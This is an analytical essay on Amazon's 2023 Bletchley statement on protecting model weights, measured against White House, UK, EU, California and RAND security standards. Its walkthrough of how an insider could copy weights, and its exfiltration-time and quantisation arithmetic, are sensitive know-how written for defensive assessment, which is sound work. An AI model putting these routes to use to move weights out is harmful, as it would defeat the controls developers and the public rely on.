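# Amazon's 2023 Bletchley pledge on security controls and protecting model weights

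## What Amazon was asked and what it had already promised

On 27 October 2023 Amazon published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), or the Bletchley statement, an account of its AI safety policies. The British government had asked for it ahead of the AI Safety Summit, which brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park the following week, and had put the same questions to Amazon's main competitors. The statement has a section on security controls, including the protection of model weights. Amazon had already made a commitment on this subject three months earlier, as part of a set it joined at the White House. The two texts need reading together, because the White House commitments contain most of what Amazon promised, while most of the detail is in the Bletchley statement.

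### What weights are and why theft matters

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good enough, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Ergo, a model that Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled work, but anyone with access to them and enough storage can make a copy.

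So a thief avoids the cost of training, which is the commercial worry. The safety worry is that the thief also avoids the developer's controls. Amazon offers its models to customers through Bedrock, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the Bletchley statement, Amazon describes filters on Bedrock that check what users type and what models produce, automated detection of repeated abuse, and a right to suspend customers who break the rules. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, as when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can gradually remove the refusals with further training, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

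The harm from stealing a model's weights depends on the model. In 2023 Amazon judged that its own Titan models posed no added safety risk over a baseline such as access to the internet. If that was right, the theft of a Titan model would have hurt Amazon's business but posed little danger to the public. Protecting weights matters more as models become more capable, and company policies reflect this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks. Eleven of the policies, Amazon's among them, include measures to secure weights.

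### The White House commitment

In July 2023 the Biden administration and several leading AI companies agreed on eight voluntary commitments. The third is to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach. The text of the commitment, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, breaks down into four duties:

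1. Treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property, especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats.
2. Limit access to the weights to people whose job function requires it.
3. Establish a robust insider threat detection programme, consistent with the protection the company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets.
4. Store the weights, and work with them, in an appropriately secure environment, to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release.

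Some of these duties are easier to check than others. Duty 2 is the most concrete, because an auditor could test it with a list of names and job descriptions. Duty 3 is judged against how the company treats its own secrets, so a company with poor protection everywhere could meet it, and outsiders cannot see that treatment. Duty 4 depends on the word "appropriately", which neither the companies nor the White House defined.

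Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, a narrower scope than the heading suggests. The White House gave examples of the released models that a new one would have to surpass: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The model-specific commitments therefore did not cover Titan, Amazon's own model at the time. When Amazon joined, it likewise called the commitments "forward-looking" and said they concerned future models. When it later announced that it was joining a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, it credited the commitments with "ambitious and concrete objectives".

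Whether Amazon ever built a model that the commitment covers depends on whether the "current" frontier means the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier at any given time. Amazon (2026) compares its model Ergo with rivals on twelve benchmarks. Ergo beats GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than GPT-4, on all twelve, but trails Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on ten. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the commitment almost certainly covered Ergo's weights until Amazon released them. It probably never covered them if the frontier moves. The fixed reading seems better because the White House named the models it had in mind, and because a moving frontier would exempt every company except the leader.

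The word "unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer keeps to itself, no matter how many customers use the model. A customer who uses a model through Bedrock sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the weights.

### The British request

Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, sent her request to the companies in September 2023. She asked them to outline their policies in nine areas:

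- responsible capability scaling, meaning a plan for managing risk as models grow stronger
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including securing model weights
- reporting structures for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
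- data input controls and audits

The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies that answered: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page collecting the answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), includes a seventh, from Inflection.

The security question begins by noting that people could misuse model access, weights and the materials behind a model, such as its architecture, training data and infrastructure details, particularly as models become more capable. It then asks what "policies and practices" each company has to protect its systems and information from theft, damage or loss, and to ensure only authorised and trusted people can access them.

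This is a mild question, milder than some of the others. The government asked under what conditions a company would think it unsafe to continue scaling capabilities. It also asked for response times to misuse and how the company measures whether its monitoring works. For security, it asked only for a description of whatever the company had. A company could answer in full without naming an attacker it expected to stop or giving a date by which its security would improve.

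On the same day the government published its own paper, also titled "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", which listed 42 practices across the nine areas. The list had no legal force. According to the press release, the processes did not represent "government policy that must be enacted", and the government offered them as a point of reference for companies and a companion for readers of their policies. Some of the practices were already in use at some AI organisations, while others were still ideas that academics and civil society were discussing. The list is a fair way to assess Amazon's answer, but Amazon broke no rule where it fell short of an item, and the question it had to answer was much less specific than the list.

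### In what sense the answer is a pledge

Amazon wrote the security section almost entirely in the present tense. In the one sentence that deals directly with weights, Amazon says its "logical and physical security" protects the Titan models, including their weights. Logical security means software protections such as access rules, and physical security means guarded data centres. The rest of the section describes how AWS builds software, checks identities, watches for insider threats and controls entry to its buildings. It includes some firm internal rules, such as a requirement that AWS mitigate significant security risks before launching a service. But Amazon sets no target or deadline for protecting weights, names no level of model capability at which protection would have to increase, and gives outsiders no way to confirm its claims.

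Elsewhere in the same document, Amazon did discuss future work, saying that it intended to join industry-wide programmes for sharing threat information and was exploring watermarks for AI-generated images and sound. In the section on data, it also said that independent assessors validate AWS's security controls. That assurance concerns the cloud that customers use, and Amazon did not tie it to the weights of its own models.

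Strictly, the security section contains no promise that Amazon could break. If the company had dropped one of the practices a month later, the description would have been out of date, but Amazon would not have broken any undertaking in the text. Calling the text a pledge is still defensible, on two grounds. First, Amazon told a government publicly how it guards something dangerous to lose, and readers may reasonably expect that the account was true and that the company would not quietly let its practices fall below that standard. Second, the UK Government published the answers to show how companies were "putting into practice AI safety commitments", and Amazon had made a commitment on this subject in July. On this reading, the Bletchley statement is Amazon's evidence for how it meets the four duties. The reading is weakened by the fact that Titan, the only model family whose weights the section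 mentions, was outside the scope of those duties.

### What binds Amazon now

Amazon has never withdrawn from the White House commitments, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty. In 2025 it added its own voluntary policy, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, under which it applies safeguards once a model crosses set thresholds of dangerous capability. The European Union and California have since introduced legally binding obligations.

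The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon was among the Code's first 26 signatories, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon without the qualification attached to xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for these providers took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model followed on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

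The Code is far more specific about weights than anything Amazon had agreed to in 2023. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. An appendix lists the measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights. They encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only into memory that does not persist. The White House text limits access to those whose job requires it, and the Code adds multi-factor authentication and a review of the access list at least every six months. To guard against insiders, signatories use background checks, training and periodic integrity tests of staff. A signatory may depart from a listed measure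 if it achieves the same objective by other means and justifies the choice.

It must also report all this to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. It must explain how its measures meet the Security Goal and how far they align with outside guidance, such as a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing weights. The Office therefore now receives the information that the Bletchley statement left out. The public has less access, because the Office handles what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules.

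Two conditions limit what Amazon's signature commits it to. First, the security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies without such a model to sign the chapter, so the signature alone does not show that Amazon has one. Second, the security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. In Amazon's own table, the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, while Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's internal ones. Whether that makes Ergo "inferior" is arguable, but the question no longer affects Ergo, because Amazon has published its weights and the commitment lapses on publication. The exemption still matters for the models Amazon keeps closed, since any that are weaker than Kimi or Ergo need no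 protection under this part of the Code.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law sets no minimum level of security but holds the developer to its own framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation,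 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch", and legislators had dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Amazon's revenue is many times that amount, but it is unclear whether any of its models meets the computing threshold. If none does, these duties do not apply to Amazon.

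The four duties are best treated as still in force, although the new rules may have ended the old promise. The companies intended the White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and both the AI Act and SB 53 deal with the security of weights. But the White House announced the commitments as a first step towards binding American rules, and SB 53, a state disclosure law with no security standard, is a poor substitute for those. European law does set a standard, but it covers a different jurisdiction and has an exemption that the White House text lacks. It would be strange if Amazon could escape a duty to protect its weights by citing laws that may not apply to its models, and there is no sign that it has tried.

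## Checking Amazon's controls against the two governments' requests

The security section of the Bletchley statement mentions model weights only once, where Amazon says that its general security covers the weights of its Titan models. Readers therefore have to work out what each control would do to protect a file of weights.

### The controls one by one

Amazon bases its approach on four principles. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Need-to-know applies the same idea to information, so an employee with clearance for confidential material still needs a reason to see a particular piece of it. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task between people so that nobody can complete it alone. Defence in depth uses several protections so that one failure does not let an attacker through. A researcher who only tests Titan's answers needs to send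 prompts, not read the weights, so least privilege should deny that researcher access to them. But a company could follow all four principles and still let hundreds of people read its weights if it judged that they all needed to.

The controls that put the principles into practice matter more. AWS rents the same infrastructure to many customers, or tenants, and tenant isolation prevents each one from reaching the others' programs and data. This should stop an AWS customer from reaching Titan's weights through shared hardware. It doesn't protect the weights from Amazon's own Titan staff, who work inside the isolated environment.

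AWS manages people's identities centrally and requires them to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. An attacker with a fake login page can capture a password and a texted code, then use both on the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware security keys, tie the login to the real site, so the fake page captures nothing useful. Programs need credentials too, because a server that runs Titan has to load the weights. AWS issues these credentials automatically to avoid relying on permanent ones, so a credential left in a log file soon stops working. However, an attacker who controls the server would keep receiving new ones.

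Amazon combines these measures with Zero Trust, an approach in which being on the company network does not by itself give a user access. People and systems must prove who they are and that their devices are trustworthy, and fine-grained rules then determine what they can use. An intruder who got into the company network would still need an identity with permission to open the weights.

Amazon is vaguer about encryption. It protects data according to its classification and uses encryption, tokenisation and access controls "where appropriate". Tokenisation replaces sensitive values with stand-ins, which works for card numbers but not for weights, since a model needs the actual numbers to run. Encryption would make a stolen disk unreadable without the key, but Amazon never says that it encrypts weights. It does say that it treats training data as "confidential AWS information" and encrypts it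 both in storage and in transit. Amazon probably encrypts the weights too, since it would be odd to encrypt training data, some of it public, and leave the weights readable.

Several controls apply to software. A second engineer must inspect all code before it is checked in, automated security tests run on every check-in, and a central team attacks each service before release to find weaknesses. AWS must mitigate all significant risks before launch. It also hires outside testers, whom it vets individually and reassesses every year. These controls help protect weights because a thief could use any program that loads them to steal them. But a thief could also take a model's weights during training, before the pre-launch testing. The UK Government warned of this danger, saying that models could be stolen "before important safeguards have been applied".

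The measures Amazon designed for generative AI have little to do with protecting model weights. Amazon lists automated prompt testing, guardrails, and further training that makes a model more resistant to malicious prompts. These address prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), attempts to extract data, and poisoned training data. The UK list includes model stealing, in which an attacker sends a model a very large number of queries and trains an imitation on the answers, but Amazon does not mention it.

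Amazon guards against insider threats with monitoring and assessment tools and a team of former law enforcement staff, who investigate evidence of misbehaviour. Its security teams write incident playbooks and rehearse them regularly.

Amazon describes its data centres in the most detail, and reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge found that part particularly strong. AWS assesses threats before it builds a data centre. It admits screened people in specific jobs, and anyone else must apply with a business reason. Permission lasts for a limited time and covers only the layer of the building that the person needs. AWS logs all entries, watches the sites around the clock and, when it sees a need, compares physical access records with computer records. This could expose, for example, someone using a colleague's account from inside a building that the colleague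 never entered.

### An engineer asks to read the weights

Suppose an Amazon engineer wants to read the stored weights of a Titan model, perhaps to trace a fault or to sell them. The engineer logs in with phishing-resistant authentication from a device the system recognises as trustworthy. These controls are clear and strong, but they only verify the engineer's identity.

Next, the system checks whether the person is allowed to open the file. Least privilege and need-to-know both apply, and Amazon promises "appropriate authorization" for each interaction. It does not say how many people have permission to read weights, who grants that permission or when it expires, although it does set time limits on entry to data centres.

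Perhaps nobody has permission to access the weights directly. Amazon says it uses tools that "reduce or eliminate the need for direct access" to data, and this could be the best protection for weights. *Secure Development of GenAI Systems* (Ryland, 2024), a set of workshop slides, called weights "sensitive data with no need for direct human access". Ryland was a director at Amazon Security and referred his audience to the Bletchley statement for more detail. But the slides give general advice to developers, so they are weak evidence that no one at Amazon could open Titan's weights in 2023. Staff may also still be able to access weights even if they no longer need to.

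If the engineer has permission, a second person might still have to approve the request. Amazon applies its two-person rule to code but not to reading data. Separation of duties may imply a second approver, but a single automated check against a list of permissions would also count as authorisation. Encryption helps little here, because a system that lets the engineer read the file will normally decrypt it too.

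The engineer then has to get the copy out. RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, so a transfer that large should stand out if someone is measuring outgoing traffic. Amazon does not say what its monitoring tools detect, and it mentions no cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold weights. It would use its investigators and playbooks once a tool or a colleague raised the alarm, but the copy might already have left by then.

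A dishonest engineer could also avoid requesting access by making a small change to a program that already reads the weights, so that it sends them elsewhere. Amazon's protection is clearer here, because another engineer would have to inspect the change and automated tests would run on it. Amazon does not document a second-person check on direct requests for access. The engineer might instead try to carry a drive out of a data centre, which would mean applying to enter, giving a valid reason and leaving a record. Amazon does not mention searching people as they leave.

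### The comparison line by line

The table compares Amazon's answer with the four duties in the White House commitment and the eight security practices on the UK list. "Specifically for weights" means Amazon named weights when it addressed the point. "In general terms" means it described a control that would cover weights only because it covers everything. The table is based only on Amazon's written answer, so it cannot show what Amazon did in practice.

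| Request | Closest match in Amazon's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House 1: treat weights as core intellectual property | None; Amazon gives weights no rank or class | Not addressed |
| White House 2: limit access to people whose job requires it | Least privilege, need-to-know, authorisation for each interaction | In general terms |
| White House 3: run a robust insider threat detection programme | Monitoring tools and investigators | In general terms |
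| White House 4: store and use weights in a secure environment | Logical and physical security for Titan's weights | Specifically for weights |
| UK 1: strong cyber security, including infrastructure and supply chains | Secure development, Zero Trust, penetration testing; nothing on suppliers | In general terms |
| UK 2: understand and protect assets, including weights | Titan's weights named as protected | Specifically for weights |
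| UK 3: keep up with security risks | Threat modelling, security training, threat intelligence | In general terms |
| UK 4: prepare for incidents involving AI | Playbooks and rehearsals; nothing on stolen weights | In general terms |
| UK 5: monitor system behaviour for signs of attack | Monitoring after release, abuse detection on Bedrock | In general terms |
| UK 6: help users to use AI securely | Access settings for customers, vulnerability reporting | In general terms |
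| UK 7: manage physical, personnel and cyber risks | Data centre risk assessments, combined monitoring | In general terms |
| UK 8: personnel controls against insider risk | Monitoring, investigators, screened data centre staff | In general terms |

Both "specifically for weights" results depend on the same sentence about Titan, and they are generous because Amazon named the weights without attaching a particular measure to them. Amazon does say that it protects weights, but the White House result is "not addressed" because that duty concerns how highly a company ranks them. Amazon calls its customers' fine-tuning data "valuable intellectual property" and its own training data confidential, but it doesn't describe weights in either way.

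The UK Government gave details for each practice, and Amazon does not address some of them. On insider risk, the government suggested board-level responsibility and screening for everyone with access to the organisation's assets, including contractors. Amazon mentions screening only for people who enter data centres. On assets, the government suggested tracking model versions so that a company can return to a known safe state after an attack. Amazon does not discuss this.

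The government also suggested logging what users send to a model, because some attacks rely on repeated queries. Amazon says that Bedrock does not store users' inputs or models' outputs. This protects customers' privacy but makes a slow attempt to steal a model harder to reconstruct. Amazon does use automated classifiers to detect recurring abuse, which partly serves the same purpose as logging.

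Amazon is not solely to blame for how general its answer is. The UK section has "securing model weights" in its title, but only one of its eight practices mentions weights, and the government gave no separate instructions for protecting them. Amazon's answer is reasonably complete against that list, but it does worse against the White House duties, which are entirely about weights. Those duties did not cover Titan, however, so the first four rows show how Amazon described protecting a model it had, and are not evidence that it broke the commitment.

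### Do weights need controls of their own?

Amazon mostly extended its existing cloud security to Titan, which is sensible if weights are simply data. Like a payroll database, a weights file is stored on a disk and sent over a network, and anyone with permission can open it. Thieves would probably try ordinary methods first, such as stolen logins, software flaws and bribed staff. A company that is good at protecting its customers' data from these methods should be able to protect its own weights from them too.

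NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, partly supports this view. The agencies say that security practices for ordinary IT "apply to AI systems, too". Their recommendations included phishing-resistant login, Zero Trust and outside penetration testing, all of which Amazon had already described. In one way, weights are easier to protect than other AI secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that weights are files in well-defined places, while research know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads.

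But the agencies also recommended measures specifically for weights. They said companies should limit access to a set of privileged users under two-person control and keep encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold them. They also advised companies to harden the interfaces through which programs reach weights and to "aggressively isolate" the storage, for example in a separate enclave. Amazon had not failed this standard, because the guidance came out six months after its answer and was mainly for organisations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in private clouds. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote it, so by April 2024 part of the government that had accepted general answers was recommending specific controls.

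RAND, which interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, gives the best reasons for treating weights differently. Most work with weights does not require anyone to read the whole file, whereas people need to read what is in a payroll database. A company can therefore build an interface that lets programs run the model but makes the weights difficult to copy. Weights are also very large, so a company can more easily notice or block their transfer. But a commercial model has to stay online for customers, so its owner cannot lock the weights in an offline vault. The general controls in Amazon's answer do not use these advantages, and the answer does not mention the difficulty of protecting a model that must stay online.

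The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggested that tighter interfaces would ease the disagreement, because staff could then work with a model without being able to copy it. Amazon therefore had no agreed number to meet in 2023, though it could have given its own.

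Past incidents give little basis for choosing between the two views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. The absence of confirmed thefts is somewhat reassuring, but a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

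The case for weight-specific controls is stronger, mainly because of insiders. General controls check whether a person has permission, but protect much less against someone who has it. An attacker who takes over an authorised engineer's computer benefits from the same gap. AWS accepted a version of this argument in April 2024, when it listed keeping weights inaccessible to a customer's own staff among its principles for secure AI infrastructure. The gap probably mattered little to the public in the case of Titan, which Amazon judged to add no safety risk.

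### Other developers' weights

Titan was probably not the most sensitive model in AWS's data centres. In the Bletchley statement, Amazon lists the other models it offered on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Command and Meta's Llama 2. Anyone could download Llama 2, so there was little point in guarding AWS's copy. But Anthropic kept Claude's weights private, and the White House had named Claude 2 among the models that defined the frontier.

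Amazon says nothing specific about protecting these weights. Its general controls cover AWS as a whole, so they presumably apply, but the sentence that mentions weights refers only to Titan. The British government had asked how Amazon protected "your systems and information", which arguably includes a rival's weights on Amazon's systems. It is less clear whether the White House commitment requires a company to protect someone else's model that it hosts.

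Bedrock also increases the number of copies of model weights. Amazon says customers can make a private copy of a base model and train it further on their own data. One of RAND's urgent recommendations is to keep all copies of weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Private copies can meet this recommendation if they stay on a few tightly controlled systems, but Amazon does not say where it keeps them.

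According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each outside developer's models run in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer. It also means Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to guard the copies of Claude on Bedrock. Any promises Amazon has made about guarding them are presumably in private contracts.

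## Placing Amazon on RAND's security levels

Amazon would need much stronger controls to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service than from a hobbyist hacker. But Amazon named no attacker in its Bletchley statement, and the British government had not asked it to. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, divides attackers into five classes and sets out the protection a developer would probably need against each.

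### How RAND set the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security in government, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might reach the weights, from the interviews and published material. They fall into nine categories: unauthorised code, compromised credentials, flaws in the access control system, ways around the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence. The experts then helped estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. Scores range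 from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%).

RAND used these scores to decide where most protections belong. A protection generally goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the vector that the protection counters. For bribery, the two weakest classes score 1 and the third scores 4. This fits with where RAND first asks for an insider threat programme, at the third level. RAND then revised the lists in further rounds with the experts.

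The five levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers they should probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack widely without choosing a target.
- **SL2:** most professionals who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
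- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, even if a company guards its data centres very well, a thief can still steal the weights if there is a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

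The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Placing a company at the lower levels is therefore less contentious than placing it near the top.

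### What the Bletchley statement supports

The table lists only the main measures at each level. Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, uses hardware to protect data even while a program is working on it.

| Level | Main measures RAND asks for | In Amazon's 2023 answer | Missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted weights, access controls, access logs, least privilege, multi-factor login, secure data centres, basic incident response | Access controls, least privilege, multi-factor login, secure data centres, incident playbooks | Encryption of weights, a log of who opens them |
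| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, 256-bit encryption with managed keys, hardware-based login, tracking of copies, supplier reviews, outside security tests | Phishing-resistant login, outside testers, secure software development | Where weights are kept, how their keys are managed, tracking of copies, supplier reviews |
| SL3 | Few storage locations, interfaces that resist copying, caps on the number of people with access, staff screening, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence | Insider monitoring and investigators, second-engineer checks on code, tools that reduce direct access to data | Copy-resistant interfaces for weights, numbers of people with access, screening of staff who handle weights, independent layers |
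| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers | None | All of these |
| SL5 | Fully isolated networks or purpose-built tamperproof devices, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | None | All of these |

The 2023 text supports SL1 and part of SL2. It would be too harsh to place Amazon below SL1 because it did not say that it encrypted weights or logged who opened them. RAND asks only for "best effort" encryption at SL1, and Amazon probably did encrypt its weights, as it did its training data. The gaps at SL2 are more serious, especially in tracking copies, since RAND treats control over copies as a prerequisite for many other protections.

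Amazon's long account of its data centres is of limited help to its placement, because RAND considers SL2's data-centre requirement met if a developer stores its weights with a standard cloud provider. At SL3, RAND asks for more, including a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". GovCloud is a separate part of AWS for US government work and other sensitive uses.

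The main obstacle to SL3 is the requirement that even authorised staff be unable to read the weights directly. RAND offers three ways to meet it. Staff can work through an interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for copying. They can run any code they like in an environment that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. RAND suggests limiting the second arrangement to 100 people, the third to 50, and the power to copy weights to 20. Amazon's tools for reducing direct access to data could be part of such a system, but Amazon did not say whether they covered weights.

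Amazon names defence in depth as a principle, but RAND's idea of independent layers is stricter. It requires the security team to believe that each layer would hold even if every other layer failed, and to test each one separately.

None of this proves that Amazon lacked the missing measures, since the government had asked only a general question. At SL4, RAND also wants companies to treat important details of how they protect weights as sensitive, so a company with better security might publish less. Amazon's Bletchley statement left out at least one protection the company already had. It did not mention Nitro, the hardware and software that isolates AWS's rented servers from one another and from AWS staff, which launched in 2017. The placement therefore describes what Amazon told the public, and Amazon's real security may have been higher.

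### How long copying would take

Limiting the rate of outbound data can stretch the theft of a model's weights from hours to months, which gives the security team more time to notice. One terabyte, a plausible size for a frontier model's weights, is 8 trillion bits. Copying that much data takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

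RAND suggests much tighter limits than either. For researchers who run their own code on the weights at SL3, its example is to limit output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take over a century. At SL4, its example is a limit of 5% per year across all connections, enforced by hardware such as low-capacity cables, so a full copy would take at least 20 years.

A thief may not need the full file, however, because models often still perform decently when each weight is cut to four bits. If the terabyte file used 16 bits per weight, the reduced version would be 250 gigabytes, and the 93 days would shrink to 23. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

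Such limits are hard to combine with a busy commercial service, because answers to customers also count as outbound data. If each token, the word fragment a model produces, takes four bytes and each customer receives 100 tokens a second, a 1-megabit connection could serve about 300 customers at a time. Under the 5% limit, an installation holding a one-terabyte model could serve an average of about four. This may be partly why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. RAND said the right threshold needed more research.

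Amazon reports no limit of this kind in either the Bletchley statement or its 2025 framework. The framework describes firewalls and network traffic logs, which could block some routes and reveal a large transfer. But logs do not slow a transfer, and at a gigabit per second someone would have to read them and react within about two hours.

### What Amazon has disclosed about its own models

The security appendix of the Frontier Model Safety Framework is the most useful later source because it covers frontier models that Amazon develops itself. Amazon says it stores model data, including the intermediate versions saved during training, with 256-bit encryption and keeps the keys in a certified key management service. Engineers must belong to an approved permission group and log in with a hardware token to work with any model system or data. Amazon regularly audits the groups that control production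 systems, so that as few people as possible have privileged access. It also vets component suppliers and pays outsiders who report security flaws.

These details fill most of the gaps at SL1 and SL2, so the public text now supports SL2, with one doubt. Amazon says it encrypts the "local, temporary copies of model data" that staff use for experiments. RAND calls for weights to stay on servers from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 researchers should not be able to make extra copies on their own. "Local" might mean a server's own disk rather than a laptop, and the copies might not contain full weights. Amazon could resolve this by stating where these copies may exist and who tracks them.

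The framework also brings Amazon closer to SL3. Amazon says it runs background checks on employees where local law allows, watches for unusual access to sensitive resources, and applies two-person rules to more sensitive operations. But it does not say how many people can access the weights, or whether its researchers work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. It also does not mention repeat screening, which RAND calls for every six months for staff with access to weights.

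Amazon calls these practices a baseline for more advanced security that it is still developing. If a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, Amazon promises to add security measures against unauthorised access to the weights and not to deploy the model until its safeguards are adequate. It does not say which attackers those measures should stop. Delaying deployment does not protect a finished model from theft while it is stored on Amazon's servers. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a later version could change the details and its placement on RAND's levels.

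Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) focuses on its Nova models. Amazon submitted it to a voluntary reporting scheme run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page refers readers back to the safety framework for how it evaluates these models. The OECD submission is another account by Amazon that draws on the same policy, so it is weak grounds for placing Amazon at a higher level.

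### Nitro and Mantle

In April 2024 AWS explained how Nitro protects AI systems. Nitro prevents AWS employees from accessing the servers that customers rent, as AWSInsider (2024) reported, so it protects the weights of any model customers run on them. This claim is better supported than most of Amazon's. AWS says that NCC Group, an independent cybersecurity firm, validated the design, and AWS's service terms include the controls that keep its operators out.

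Amazon trains and runs its own models on Nitro servers too, but its model developers are then in the position of the customer. Nitro should stop a data centre technician from reading Nova's weights, but it would not stop a Nova engineer who has permission to use the server. AWS sells a product for that problem, Nitro Enclaves, which shields sensitive data from a customer's own users and programs. Amazon does not say in its framework that its model teams use it.

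Amazon also says that Nitro provides "confidential computing", which is part of RAND's SL4, but RAND defines it more strictly. The protected hardware must generate the key to the weights, never release it, and withstand physical attack. It may run only audited, signed code that returns the model's answers and cannot output the weights. Amazon has not said that its own models run under all these conditions, so Nitro does not raise the placement of Amazon's weights above SL2.

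Mantle, a newer system that runs models on Bedrock, comes closer to what RAND describes. According to AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS operators cannot sign in to the underlying computers, because AWS left out the tools for doing so. Software updates need a verified signature. The services that handle weights also produce signed measurements of the software they run, which makes unauthorised changes easier to detect. These measures protect weights, although AWS's explicit promise in the post is that nobody can access customers' prompts and the models' answers.

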